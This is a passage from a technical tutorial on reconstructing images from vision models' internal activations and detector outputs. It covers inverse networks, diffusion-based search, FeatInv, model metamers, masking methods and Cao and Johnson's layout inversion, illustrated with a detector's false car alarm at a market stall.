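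A learned prior could have added objects to the pictures. That is unlikely to explain the higher score, because an added object only counted if it belonged to the right class, and the HOG vector was the only source of information about the class. The study therefore gives good evidence that HOG vectors contain more about an object than people can see in the standard diagram. It is weaker evidence about false alarms, since every window contained a real object. A score of 38.3% is also still low for someone who wants to judge a single error from one picture.

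### Trained inverse networks

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, the inverse network g, to do the whole inversion, taking activations as input and outputting an image. Training adjusts g's weights to reduce the average squared pixel error, ||x − g(f(x))||², over many photographs x. After training, each inversion takes one pass through g. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), a survey, describes this reduction in computation as the main advantage over pixel search. Like the dictionary, an inverse network needs no gradients from f.

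Unlike the objective at the start of the section, this one compares only pixels, not activations. Suppose the feature is the absolute difference |x₁ − x₂|, the recorded value is 0.4, and half the training images with that value are (0.7, 0.3) and half are (0.3, 0.7). The guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, (0.5, 0.5). That image is plain grey and its feature value is 0, so it does not match the recorded activation, even though both kinds of training image do.

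Real reconstructions are blurry for the same reason. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), a follow-up, notes that the earlier inverse networks got colours and rough positions right but smoothed the picture too much, because they averaged all the possible reconstructions. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) says that this line of work addressed the problem with an adversarial loss. Another network learns to tell reconstructions from photographs, and the inverse network gets a lower loss when that network classifies its output as a photograph. The texture becomes sharper, but the extra detail comes from the prior. The 2018 paper instead replaced the single prediction with a density model, which describes a range of possible images.

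Dosovitskiy and Brox trained an inverse network to reconstruct photographs from the higher layers of another network. It recovered colours and rough contours, even from the predicted class probabilities alone. The predictions include a probability for every class, and even the small ones vary with the picture. Two photographs with the same top class can therefore have quite different probabilities for the other classes, and the inverse network can learn which colours and layouts tend to go with each pattern.

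### Searching with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps until a realistic picture remains. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, used one as the prior for inversion. They were studying privacy, and wanted to know whether a server could recover a photograph if a phone ran the first layers of a network on it and sent the server the activations.

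The method searches over the generator's starting noise instead of adjusting pixels directly. In each round, it rescales the noise to the mean and spread of the generator's usual starting noise, generates an image, runs that image through the target network and compares the activations with the recorded ones. It then adjusts the noise to reduce the sum of the activation difference and a total variation penalty. One inversion takes 1,500 rounds of 20 denoising steps each, or 30,000 steps in total, and the program has to compute gradients back through them.

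On 100 ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues compared this method with pixel search and with a search that used only the decoder, the final stage of the generator, which turns a compressed code into pixels. The table gives the structural similarity between each reconstruction and the original photograph at three depths of ResNet-50. A value of 1 means the two images are identical.

| What the method searches over | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 |
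|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Input to the decoder | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Input to the full diffusion model | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

All three methods started from the same activations, so layer 36 still held much of the information about the picture, even though pixel search with weak penalties failed to recover it. An engineer who gets an unrecognisable image from a deep layer should try a stronger prior before concluding that the features have discarded the object.

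At layer 48 the diffusion search failed too, with a similarity of 0.03. Zhang and colleagues then gave the generator a short text describing the background, such as "blue sky" or "snow", and the similarity rose to 0.54. They had picked photographs with simple backgrounds for this test, and the text described most of the picture. In another case they supplied a description of a yellow pickup by a road, but the reconstruction did not improve. They suggest that the text misdescribed the vehicle and led the generator to the wrong shape and position.

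A text prompt can mislead someone explaining a detector error. If the engineer prompts the generator with "a car", she will probably get something like a car whether or not the stall's activations resemble those of a car. She should leave the prompt empty, or at least use the same neutral text for every case.

Zhang and colleagues also inverted an object detector, a version of YOLO built on ResNet-50. They report an inception score of 6.32 for images generated from layer 36, against 1.29 for pixel search. The inception score measures how realistic and varied a set of images looks, without comparing them with the originals. The scores therefore show that the diffusion prior made convincing pictures from the detector's activations, but not how faithful those pictures were.

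### Choosing between the methods

Pixel search, paired dictionaries and the first inverse networks are now of historical interest, but later methods still involve the same design choices. Later work, including that of Zhang and colleagues, used stronger generators, and in 2025 *FeatInv* conditioned a diffusion model on the activations. The methods differ mainly in how much computation they need and where they get the detail missing from the activations.

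| Method | Preparation | Work for each image | Typical result | Source of the missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | None | Many passes forwards and backwards through the detector | Good from early layers, poor from deep ones | Simple penalties on brightness and roughness |
| Paired dictionary | A few hours | Under two seconds in 2013 | Recognisable outlines, little fine detail | Learned patches |
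| Inverse network | Training for each layer | One pass | Rough colours and positions, blurred | An average over training photographs |
| Diffusion search | None if a generator is available | 30,000 denoising steps | Detailed and realistic | The generator's training photographs and any prompt |

Blur in a picture from an inverse network is a sign that many images fit the activations. A diffusion model produces sharp detail even when many images fit, so a viewer cannot tell from the picture which details the activations determined and which the model added.

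A slow search is practical for a single puzzling case, but an inverse network is more practical for comparing hundreds of errors or looking at the same error at several layers. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two approaches by training a network to predict the diffusion model's starting noise from the activations. Trained on only 4,096 photographs, it reached a similarity of 0.67 at layer 36, below the 0.88 of the full search but well above the 0.07 of an inverse network trained without the generator.

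### Inverting a detection transformer in modules

*Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues, 2024) adapts inverse networks to large modern models. Researchers had rarely used them on such models, partly because the original approach needs a separate network for each layer of interest, and each network has to map that layer's activations all the way back to pixels.

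DETR, the detection transformer from the previous section, has four stages: a ResNet-50 backbone, an encoder that exchanges information between the cells of the backbone's grid, a decoder with its queries, and a prediction head. Rathjens and colleagues train one inverse module for each stage. The inverse decoder, for example, takes the decoder's output and learns to reconstruct the encoder's output, with squared error as its loss. To generate an image from the decoder's output, they run the inverse decoder, inverse encoder and inverse backbone in that order.

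The modular approach trains fewer parameters than the original. If a model has p parameters split equally across n stages, the original approach trains inverse networks of 1, 2, … up to n stages, with p(n + 1)/2 parameters in total. The modular approach trains each stage once, for a total of p parameters. With four stages, the original approach trains 2.5 times as many parameters.

The actual saving for DETR was larger, because the stages differ in size. The inverse backbone has about 79 million parameters, and the original approach needs four copies of it. In total, the original approach has 358 million parameters and the modular version has 96 million. On one A100 processor, each pass through the data took 114 minutes with the original approach and 51 minutes with the modular version. At the roughly 100 passes that Rathjens and colleagues used, the modular version takes about 85 hours to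 train, although they found that most modules performed well after 20 passes.

They also inverted a Vision Transformer (ViT), an image classifier that cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, converts each into a vector, or token, with a linear step, and then processes the tokens with an encoder. Because the linear step is so small, the modular approach saved almost nothing for ViT.

#### Testing whether the blur reflects the activations

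Reconstructions from DETR's later stages are blurry. The activations may have lost the detail, or the inverse network may simply be too weak to recover it. To tell these apart, Rathjens and colleagues continued training DETR and ViT with a mixed loss,

λ × (reconstruction error) + (1 − λ) × (the model's usual loss)

while an inverse network learned alongside. With λ = 0 the model keeps its normal goal. With λ = 1 it only has to make its activations easy to turn back into the image. They tried 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.

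The reconstructions showed fine detail at high values of λ. As λ fell, they became blurrier, but detection and classification improved. An inverse network of this design can therefore show detail when the activations contain it in an accessible form, which suggests that the blur at λ = 0 comes largely from the model rather than the inverse network. However, the ordinary activations may still hold detail in a form that this inverse network cannot decode. The diffusion results for ResNet-50 support taking this possibility seriously, because a better prior recovered a picture that pixel search had missed.

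#### Why the error can exceed that of a grey image

Reconstructions from DETR's decoder and prediction head show recognisable objects, even though their average squared pixel error was higher than that of the mean image. The mean image is the average of the whole dataset, a greyish picture without any structure.

Squared error penalises a displaced object twice, once where the object should be and once where it appears. For example, in a row of four pixels with brightness 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, the bright pixel is the object. A uniform row of 0.5, with no object, is wrong only at the second pixel, so its average squared error is 0.25/4 = 0.0625. The row 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 has the object one pixel too far to the right, and its error is (0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125, twice as high. Wrong colours have a similar effect, so a blue bus reconstructed in bright red has a higher error than one reconstructed in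 grey.

DETR's late reconstructions contain many such changes in position, shape and colour. Pixel error penalises these changes, so an inverse network trained directly from the decoder to the pixels learns to output grey where the correct values are uncertain. The modular chain does this less, because only its last module is trained on pixel error. Each earlier module must predict a complete set of activations for the stage before it, which Rathjens and colleagues argue pushes it towards plausible content. Errors also build up along the chain, because each module passes its imperfect output to the next.

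At the decoder, the original approach had a lower pixel error than the modular version (0.064 against 0.094). The modular version had a better Fréchet inception distance (156 against 310), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. ViT preserves most of the image, and there the original approach did better on pixel error and on perceptual measures.

#### What the stages of DETR and ViT preserve

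Reconstructions from DETR's backbone keep the layout and the coarse shape of objects but are already blurred. From the encoder onwards, colours shift and backgrounds fade. In the decoder's reconstructions, a person's raised hand is lowered and the person is taller, sunflowers become a generic green plant, and a man with a tie seems to be wearing a suit. A row of bollards, which DETR had not detected, disappears. ViT's reconstructions stay close to the photograph throughout.

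To study colour, Rathjens and colleagues used outlines from the COCO dataset to recolour single objects in six ways: three changed the hue to red, green or blue, two rotated it by 120 or 240 degrees, and one removed the colour. The new colours were still visible in reconstructions from DETR's backbone, faded in those from the encoder and almost gone in those from the decoder. A green stop sign and a blue bus were reconstructed as red, a recoloured bear as brown, and a grey giraffe as yellow. With ViT, the new colours remained in reconstructions from every stage.

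They also measured how much the reconstructions of the six versions differed. For DETR, the difference shrank up to the encoder, as expected, but at the decoder it rose again to the level of the inputs, which they attribute to distorted shapes. A pixel measure alone would therefore have hidden the loss of colour that is obvious in the pictures.

If colour matters little to DETR's later stages, recolouring a photograph should do little harm to its detections. Rathjens and colleagues tested this by recolouring whole photographs. DETR's performance hardly changed, while ViT's accuracy fell. The two models had different tasks and photographs, so they can only be compared loosely, but the DETR result agrees with the reconstructions. It can also help diagnose errors. If a DETR model reported a car at the market stall, for example, the colour of the barrels would be an unlikely cause.

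ViT and DETR differ in training data, task and architecture. Rathjens and colleagues inverted a ViT-style model with different training data and found the same detail as in ViT. They then retrained DETR to classify images, and its reconstructions still changed colour and shape. When they removed the later blocks of its ResNet backbone, more of the original colour and detail survived in the later stages. The backbone therefore seems to be a major cause of the changes, though they don't claim it is the only one.

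#### What the inverse modules add

The red bus has two possible explanations. DETR's decoder may represent a bus as red whatever its actual colour, or it may record no colour, in which case the inverse modules would fill in the colour that buses usually had in their training photographs. Rathjens and colleagues describe DETR as moving objects towards prototypes, which sounds like the first explanation, but the second fits the pictures equally well. In the second, as in the two-pixel example, a prior supplies whatever the activation doesn't specify. Either explanation could also account for the suit around the tie.

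They tested part of this by training versions of the inverse backbone with two other losses, one that rewards similar structure and one that rewards similarity as measured by a neural network. The bus still turned red and the suit still appeared, so the choice of pixel error did not cause either result. But all the versions were trained on the same COCO photographs, so the test provides little evidence about the influence of the training images.

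In another experiment, they replaced a random 20% of DETR's backbone tokens with identical noise before reconstructing the image. The pictures were slightly blurrier and their colours changed a little, but nobody could have told from them which tokens were noise, because the inverse backbone had filled the gaps with plausible content. An inverse backbone that had to rebuild each patch from its own token made the damage visible, but its pictures were much worse. In ViT, the noise stayed in the patches where they had put it.

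Rathjens and colleagues also ran DETR on its own reconstructions. Its average precision, a standard detection score with a maximum of 1, was 0.05 on images reconstructed from the backbone and 0.03 on those from the decoder. ViT still classified 60% of its encoder reconstructions correctly. A person may recognise a bus in a DETR reconstruction, but DETR mostly fails to detect the objects there, so the reconstruction is unlikely to produce activations close to the original ones. If the engineer inverted the stall's activations this way and saw a low vehicle with two wheels, she would have a hypothesis about the false alarm, but she would still need an image that DETR reports as a car.

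## Generating several images that share the same activations

Suppose the engineer inverts the stall's activations and gets a red hatchback facing left on a wet road. She cannot tell from one picture which of these details came from the activations and which came from the prior. If she generates twenty pictures, the colour and direction may vary while every picture has a low body above two dark circles. The body and circles are then more likely than the colour and direction to have come from the activations.

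*High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) gives the rule that the activations encode whatever the generated images have in common and do not encode whatever varies. However, variation is evidence that a detail is not encoded only if the images match the activations closely, because otherwise a change of colour, for example, could be part of the mismatch. A shared detail can also come from the generator's prior. If nearly all the cars in its training photographs are on roads, the generator may put a road in all twenty pictures whatever the activations contain.

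### Penalising images that look alike

The paired dictionary from the previous section gives the same image each time for the same features. To get several, Vondrick and colleagues added a penalty for similarity in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*. For N images, the program minimises

Σᵢ ||f(xᵢ) − φ||² + γ Σ S(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the second sum covers every pair of images and S measures how alike the two are:

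S(x, y) = (xᵀAy)²

The matrix A determines which similarities count. In the simplest version, A is the identity matrix, so S multiplies the two images pixel by pixel, adds the products and squares the total.

The two-pixel detector records only the difference x₁ − x₂, which is 0.4 for a first image of (0.7, 0.3). The penalty for a second image is found by multiplying its pixels by the matching pixels of the first, adding the products and squaring the total. An exact copy has a total of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so its penalty is 0.58², or about 0.34. The image (0.12, −0.28) has a total of 0.084 − 0.084 = 0, so it has no penalty, and its pixels still differ by 0.4. Comparing the two images shows that the detector recorded the difference but not the average brightness. The total is squared because otherwise the first image's negative, (−0.7, −0.3), would count as extremely different from it, although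 it has the same outlines.

Other choices of A target particular properties. The colour version compares only the average red, green and blue of the two images. The edge version compares changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which moves edges to new places. The spatial version counts only pixels in a chosen region, such as the barrels, and the engineer can combine it with either of the others.

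The weight γ sets how much mismatch the program allows for the sake of variety. Suppose one candidate has a mismatch of 1 and a similarity of 4, and another has a mismatch of 2 and a similarity of 1. With γ = 0.1, their totals are 1.4 and 2.1, so the program chooses the better match. With γ = 1, the totals are 5 and 3, so it chooses the less similar image. A high γ can therefore produce varied images that match the activations too poorly to reveal anything about the detector.

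Finding all the images at once is a hard optimisation problem. Vondrick and colleagues find them one at a time, comparing each with the earlier ones, which takes a few seconds per image. They tried this on 2,000 image windows using the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. The colour version slightly changed the hue of a cat, a floor and some grass. The edge version moved outlines so little that the researchers had to display the differences between images to make the movement visible. With HOG, a man's head shifted slightly, as expected, because HOG features tolerate small shifts within a cell.

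Simpler ways of getting variety worked less well. Adding random noise to the feature vector often gave nearly identical pictures. Excluding dictionary entries used in earlier images gave different pictures, but they no longer matched the features. Vondrick and colleagues also ran AlexNet on the first two images from each method. When the two images' features were the same distance apart, their method tended to produce pictures that differed more, especially in the colour version. They also checked whether the second image was as close to the original features as the first, but that comparison can't show whether either image was close. The pictures were blurred mixtures of dictionary entries, so they probably understate how much an image can change without affecting AlexNet's features.

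### Sampling photographs from one vector

A diffusion model produces varied images without needing a penalty, because each run starts from different random noise. Bordes and colleagues trained one, called RCDM, that uses no class labels and generates images from a single vector of 2,048 numbers computed by a ResNet-50. A learned layer shortens the vector to 512 numbers, which adjust how values are scaled in every block of the diffusion model.

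Most of the ResNet-50 networks that Bordes and colleagues studied were self-supervised, meaning that they learned without labels, typically by producing similar vectors for altered versions of the same photograph, such as different crops. To check the match, the researchers computed the vector of each generated image and ranked 50,000 validation photographs by how close their vectors were to it. Ideally, the photograph that supplied the original vector ranks first, although this only means that no other photograph was closer. Its average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for the self-supervised networks they list, but 5.65 for a network trained with labels. Most detectors learn from labels, so the weaker result is more relevant here.

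Self-supervised networks are trained with a small extra network on top, the projector, which users normally discard afterwards. Images that RCDM generated from the vector below the projector kept an animal's pose and size, while images generated from the projector's output varied much more. In a separate test, a linear classifier was also 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate on the projector's output, so the projector had evidently lost information.

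Bordes and colleagues also changed one property of a photograph at a time and generated three images from each new vector. The images reflected changes in the object's size and the background colours, and the switch from colour to greyscale, but not vertical shifts. This is better evidence than a detail shared by a single set of samples, because the generator's prior stays the same and so cannot by itself explain why the images changed. The engineer could run the same test on the stall by repainting the barrels or moving them apart.

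In another experiment, which resembles a false alarm, they made small changes to a photograph of a dog to mislead the classifier. When the network had been trained on labels, the images RCDM generated from the altered photograph's vector showed a lion. With the self-supervised networks, they still showed dogs until the changes were large enough for people to notice. In the label-trained network, the changes had therefore affected the features, not just the final layer's output. The evidence consists of a few examples, and RCDM had been trained on unaltered photographs, so it may have turned an unusual vector into the nearest familiar animal.

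### FeatInv

A single vector for the whole image poorly suits a detector that has to locate objects. *FeatInv*, which Neukirch and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in January 2026, uses the whole grid of activations instead.

1. The program runs the query image through a classifier and stores the last grid before the classifier averages its cells (for ResNet-50, the 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers per cell).
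2. Interpolation enlarges the grid to 32 by 32 cells, and a small convolutional network reduces each cell to 320 numbers. The result has the shape of the image generator's internal data.
3. The generator is MiniSD, a text-to-image diffusion model whose weights stay fixed. A second network, the control branch, starts as a copy of MiniSD's blocks. It receives the enlarged grid and adds its own output to theirs. The connecting layers start with weights of zero, so at first the branch adds nothing and MiniSD works as before.
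4. In training, the program adds noise to an ImageNet photograph. MiniSD and the branch together predict the noise, given the photograph's grid of activations, and training adjusts only the added parts. Three passes through ImageNet took 45 to 60 hours on two L40 processors.
5. Generating an image takes 50 denoising steps. A different random seed gives another image for the same activations.

MiniSD also needs a text prompt, and Neukirch and colleagues always use the same neutral one, "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image".

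The engineer can also hold the noise fixed and change the activations. Neukirch and colleagues split ConvNeXt's activations for photographs of indigo buntings, a kind of bird, into three components. They reduced one component at a time to 25% of its size and generated images from the original and altered activations with the same noise seed. The pixels that differed showed where the component affected the picture. They repeated this with five seeds and took the median difference at each pixel. One component mainly affected the sky and background, another the bird's head and breast, and the third the branches and leaves. Altered activations may not resemble those of any real photograph, which would make the generator's response to them less reliable.

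#### How closely the images match

Unlike the diffusion search in the previous section, FeatInv doesn't compare activations while it generates an image, so the match needs checking afterwards. Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 photographs, ten from each ImageNet class, and ran the reconstructions through the classifier. They tested ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and SwinV2 (a transformer).

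The table gives the median cosine similarity between corresponding cells, where 1 means the two activation vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. It also gives the share of images for which the classifier's top prediction matched its top prediction for the original photograph. For the pooled versions, Neukirch and colleagues averaged all the cells into one vector and copied it to every position before passing it to the control branch.

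| Classifier | Cosine, full grid | Same top prediction, full grid | Cosine, pooled | Same top prediction, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.09 | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 0.18 | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.14 | 23% |

A cosine of 0.40 is a loose match. Two vectors of length 1 with that cosine are √(2 − 0.8) = 1.10 apart, while each is only 1 away from a vector of zeros. With a cosine of 0.61, the distance between them is 0.88.

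The agreement between predictions is also weak evidence that the images share most of their activations. As a baseline, Neukirch and colleagues gave MiniSD only a class name and a broader category, such as a tench, "which is a kind of cyprinid". ResNet-50 predicted the named class for 68% of these images, ConvNeXt for 71% and SwinV2 for 72%. The comparison is rough, because the baseline images were scored against the named class and the reconstructions against the classifier's own earlier prediction. Still, ResNet-50's reconstructions did no better than the baseline images. An image can keep the top prediction just by showing the right kind of object, even if most of its activations are different.

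This matters when the engineer interprets variation between samples. ResNet-50's reconstructions reproduced colours and textures less accurately than those of the other two classifiers, and Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to the classifiers' features. But the cosine was only 0.40, so the control branch may instead have failed to use information that the features contained. The engineer would need samples that match much better before concluding that ResNet-50 discards a colour.

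The collapse with pooled activations also has more than one cause. Averaging the cells removes their positions, so a generated car on the wrong side of the picture gets a low cosine in most cells. But these classifiers calculate their class scores from the averaged cells, so an image that reproduced the average exactly would keep the same top prediction. Only about a fifth of the generated images kept it, so the pooled generator must also have failed to reproduce the average it was given. RCDM, by contrast, generated images from single vectors, and the nearest neighbour of these images was usually the original photograph. The pooled results are therefore evidence against this set-up rather than against single vectors in general.

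#### Testing the images on other classifiers

Neukirch and colleagues also ran the images made from each classifier's features through the other two classifiers. The table shows how often the top prediction matched the one for the original photograph.

| Features used to make the images | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on ConvNeXt | Tested on SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 60% | 65% |
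| ConvNeXt | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| SwinV2 | 77% | 79% | 81% |

The images transfer well between classifiers, which Neukirch and colleagues take as a sign that the method is robust, but this is a drawback when investigating one detector's error. ResNet-50's top prediction matched for 77% of the images made from SwinV2's features, but for only 63% of those made from its own. All three classifiers recognise a clear photograph of the right object, so their agreement does not isolate anything peculiar to ResNet-50.

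Suppose FeatInv turns the stall's ResNet-50 activations into a picture of a car. Other classifiers would probably recognise the car too, but that would only confirm that the picture shows one. Generating images from several classifiers' activations for the same photograph would be more useful. If ResNet-50's activations produced cars and SwinV2's produced barrels, the confusion would seem specific to ResNet-50. But each classifier has its own control branch, so the engineer would also have to rule out a poorly trained branch as the cause.

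### Model metamers

Images generated without a prior can look very different even when they share the same activations. In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses the term model metamer for an image or sound that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural one.

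The search started from random noise and adjusted the pixels for 24,000 steps, with no penalty for unnatural images. An image was kept only if the network assigned it the same class as the original and its activations were more similar to the original's than those of random pairs of training images were to each other. This comparison used three similarity measures and a million pairs. Correlations between the activations were generally close to 1.

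Feather and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise the images, using 400 photographs in 16 categories. Participants saw each photograph or metamer for 300 milliseconds and chose a category, so chance accuracy was about 6%. Metamers from the early stages of a network usually looked like the original photograph. Those from the latest stages of all ten networks in the main experiments were close to unrecognisable, and many looked like noise, although the networks classified them as accurately as real photographs. Self-supervised networks gave similar results.

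If FeatInv produced twenty cars from the stall's activations, that would not show that every image with those activations looks like a car. Some may look like noise, and the generator leaves these out because they are not realistic photographs. This is reasonable for a camera in a market, since it will never photograph such noise.

Other networks also generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, whereas images that FeatInv made from ResNet-50's last grid transferred well. The two methods differ in their use of a prior and in how closely they match the activations. FeatInv's images look like photographs but match only loosely, whereas the closely matched metamers depend on peculiarities of one network. People and other networks tended to recognise the same metamers, which supports the view that the unrecognisable ones reflect these peculiarities.

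Part of the difference comes from how the network was trained. Adversarial training includes images subtly altered to mislead the network, paired with their correct labels. Metamers from networks trained this way were easier for both people and other networks to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Adding the smoothness penalties from *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* to the search also helped people recognise AlexNet's metamers, but less than adversarial training did. The penalties also tended to worsen the activation match. With the strongest penalty, only 2 of 400 images passed the matching tests at AlexNet's first stage.

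A search that starts from noise may also tend to find noisy matches, because it only has to change the pixels enough to reproduce the activations. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample all metamers evenly, although recognition stayed poor when they tried other search procedures. *MAME*, a later project, uses feedback from human viewers to search for metamers.

### Removing pixels while keeping the activations

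Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, instead start from the query image and remove as much of it as they can while preserving the activations and the output. They don't use a generator, so the remaining picture contains no invented wheels or roads.

Their method multiplies the image x by a mask m, which is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to remove:

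e = m ⊙ x

A small network produces the mask and is trained to minimise a weighted sum of penalties. One measures the difference between the activations of x and e at five layers of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Others penalise changes in the class probabilities and in the top prediction. Another penalises the mask's area, so that it keeps few pixels. The network first outputs values between 0 and 1, so the sum also includes |m − m²| to push them towards 0 or 1. This term is 0 when m is 0 or 1, and 0.25 when m = 0.5. A roughness penalty discourages scattered pixels.

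A mask could meet all these conditions and still depend on the blank areas it creates. For example, a dark background might make an outline stand out. Suhail and colleagues therefore also fill the removed area with random values and penalise the mask if the prediction changes.

The results are example images from ImageNet. For an Entlebucher mountain dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels, mostly on the dog, and the classifier's confidence rose. For an otter, it kept about 2%, mainly on the face and fur. Two examples show errors by ResNet-18. It had classified a wooden toilet seat as a paint brush, and the mask kept little except a decorative print on the seat. It had classified a stinkhorn mushroom as a goldfish, and the mask kept parts of the background along with the mushroom.

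Suhail and colleagues conclude that the print explains the first error and irrelevant background the second. The print is a good hypothesis, because removing the rest of the seat did not change the prediction. The background explanation for the mushroom is less clear, because the mask kept both the object and its surroundings. The same method's masks kept anything from a small patch of a dog to the whole dog, depending on the weights of the area and roughness penalties. One mask included the dog's leash, which Suhail and colleagues interpret as a shortcut learned from photographs of dogs on leashes. A weak area penalty could also leave a leash in the mask. To check, the engineer would have to remove only the leash and see whether the prediction changed.

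A preserved prediction does not guarantee preserved activations either. Training minimises a weighted sum, so a much smaller mask can outweigh a large difference in activations. The engineer should measure that difference separately before treating the masked picture as a matching input. Even if the activations match well, a mask that kept only the ends of the two barrels would show that those pixels were enough to cause the false alarm. Like a heat map, it would not show what they have in common with a car.

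## Generating an image from an object detector's boxes and labels

The engineer can also start from the detector's final output, the list of labelled boxes, instead of its inner layers. Layout inversion generates an image for which the detector reports a chosen list. For example, she can ask for a car in the box from (64, 96) to (128, 160) and nothing else, and get one image for which the detector reports only that car. Because the complete system produces this report, including its threshold and duplicate removal, the method suits questions about the detector as a whole.

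Layout inversion shows what the detector responds to, but it does not reconstruct the query case. It uses only one label and four coordinates from the stall photograph. A photograph of a real car in the same position would give the same label and coordinates, so nothing in the input makes the search more likely to produce barrels or an awning. If the, generated picture had wheels and a windscreen, it would show features that are enough for this detector to report a car, but not whether the barrels share them. The inverse module that Rathjens and colleagues built for DETR's prediction head stays closer to the query case because its input includes each box's scores for all the classes.

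### Getting past the threshold and duplicate removal

Cao and Johnson developed layout inversion for neural detectors in 2021. The detector's post-processing prevents a search from simply adjusting the pixels to reduce the difference between the reported list and the wanted one. Suppose the detector discards candidates that score below 0.5, and the best candidate for the wanted car scores 0.30. A small change to one pixel raises the score to 0.301, but the detector still discards the candidate and the list stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero and gives the search no direction to follow. Duplicate removal has the same effect, since the detector usually still deletes a slightly better version of a deleted box.

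Cao and Johnson's solution separates the network Φ from the post-processing f. They introduce pseudo-targets Z, which specify an output for every candidate, and minimise

ℓ(f(Z), L) + λ d(Z, Φ(I)) + R(I)

where L is the wanted layout and I the image. The first term is zero if post-processing turns Z into exactly L, and infinite otherwise. The second measures how far the network's actual output is from the pseudo-targets, with weight λ, and R is the prior. Post-processing now applies only to Z, which the program can set directly, without gradients. The image affects only the other two terms, and both of those have gradients.

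The program updates Z and the image in turn, a scheme borrowed from an optimisation technique called the alternating direction method of multipliers. To update Z, it looks for the smallest change to the network's current output that would produce the wanted layout, using three rules:

1. For each wanted object, the candidate whose box overlaps it most gets the wanted label and box as its target.
2. Any other candidate that would survive post-processing gets "background" as its target.
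3. Every remaining candidate keeps its current output as its target.

The third rule covers most candidates, because post-processing discards them anyway.

### One iteration with two boxes

Suppose the wanted layout has a car from (10, 40) to (70, 80) and a person from (80, 20) to (100, 80). The image is still mostly noise, the threshold is 0.5, and the network outputs only five candidates.

| Candidate | Current label and score | Current box | Pseudo-target |
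|---|---|---|---|
| A | Car, 0.30 | (20, 40) to (80, 80) | Car, (10, 40) to (70, 80) |
| B | Car, 0.60 | (30, 40) to (90, 80) | Background |
| C | Person, 0.20 | (80, 20) to (100, 70) | Person, (80, 20) to (100, 80) |
| D | Dog, 0.70 | (110, 60) to (130, 80) | Background |
| E | Chair, 0.10 | (0, 0) to (30, 30) | No change |

At this point the detector reports B and D. Candidate A and the wanted car share 2,000 pixels and together cover 2,800, so their overlap is 2,000/2,800 = 0.71. B's overlap with the car is 1,600/3,200 = 0.50. The program therefore matches A to the car, although B scores twice as high. Post-processing the pseudo-targets would give exactly the wanted car and person.

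The program then holds the pseudo-targets fixed and changes the image. The distance d has one part for labels and one for boxes. The label part is the cross-entropy, which in its simplest form is −ln p for a candidate with score p that should have its label, and −ln(1 − p) for one that should be background. A contributes 1.20, B 0.92, C 1.61 and D 1.20, for a total of 4.93. E has no effect on the gradient because its target equals its output.

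The box part is 1 minus the generalised intersection over union. This measure takes the ordinary intersection over union and subtracts a penalty when the smallest box enclosing both boxes contains space that neither covers, so it guides the search even when the boxes do not touch. Here there is no such space, so the penalty is zero, and A contributes 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 and C contributes 1 − 0.83 = 0.17.

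The program calculates how each pixel affects the weighted total, then changes the pixels slightly to reduce that total. All the candidates depend on the same pixels, so all their outputs change, and the program sets the pseudo-targets again. Once B's score falls below 0.5, or A's score passes B's and duplicate removal deletes B, the third rule applies to B and the program stops trying to lower its score.

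Cao and Johnson run 1,000 such iterations. Their prior combines penalties on roughness and extreme pixel values with occasional blurring. Candidate A's score only has to pass 0.5 for the layout to be correct, but the cross-entropy continues to fall until the score reaches 1. The method therefore favours images that produce very confident detections. A false alarm just above the threshold may depend on much weaker cues than those in the generated image.

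### Two-stage detectors

Two-stage detectors block the gradient twice, once after each network. Cao and Johnson use one set of pseudo-targets for the region proposals and another for the final classifications, and update the image and both sets in turn. They also add a loss that improves the proposed regions, because without a proposal near where the car should appear, the second network would never score that location and its output could not guide the search there.

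They inverted the single-stage detectors RetinaNet and FCOS, and the two-stage detectors Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an extra branch that outlines each object. All four had a ResNet-50 backbone and were trained on COCO.

People in the images had shoes, trousers and faces, and cars had wheels, windows and lights. A person's posture changed with the rest of the layout, for example when they were under an umbrella or on a horse. Images from the two-stage detectors had clear outlines, while large objects from the single-stage detectors often looked like a jumble of parts. *MAC* (2023), which uses layout inversion as a step in adapting detectors, describes its results as only edge-like patterns of the foreground, so the amount of visible detail seems to depend on the set-up.

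### Running the images through other detectors

Cao and Johnson tested the method by generating images for 1,000 layouts from COCO's validation set and running each image through all four detectors. They call this test inversion transfer. The table gives the average precision of the boxes, out of 100.

| Detector used to make the images | Tested on RetinaNet | Tested on Faster R-CNN | Tested on Mask R-CNN | Tested on FCOS |
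|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 91.6 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 61.0 |
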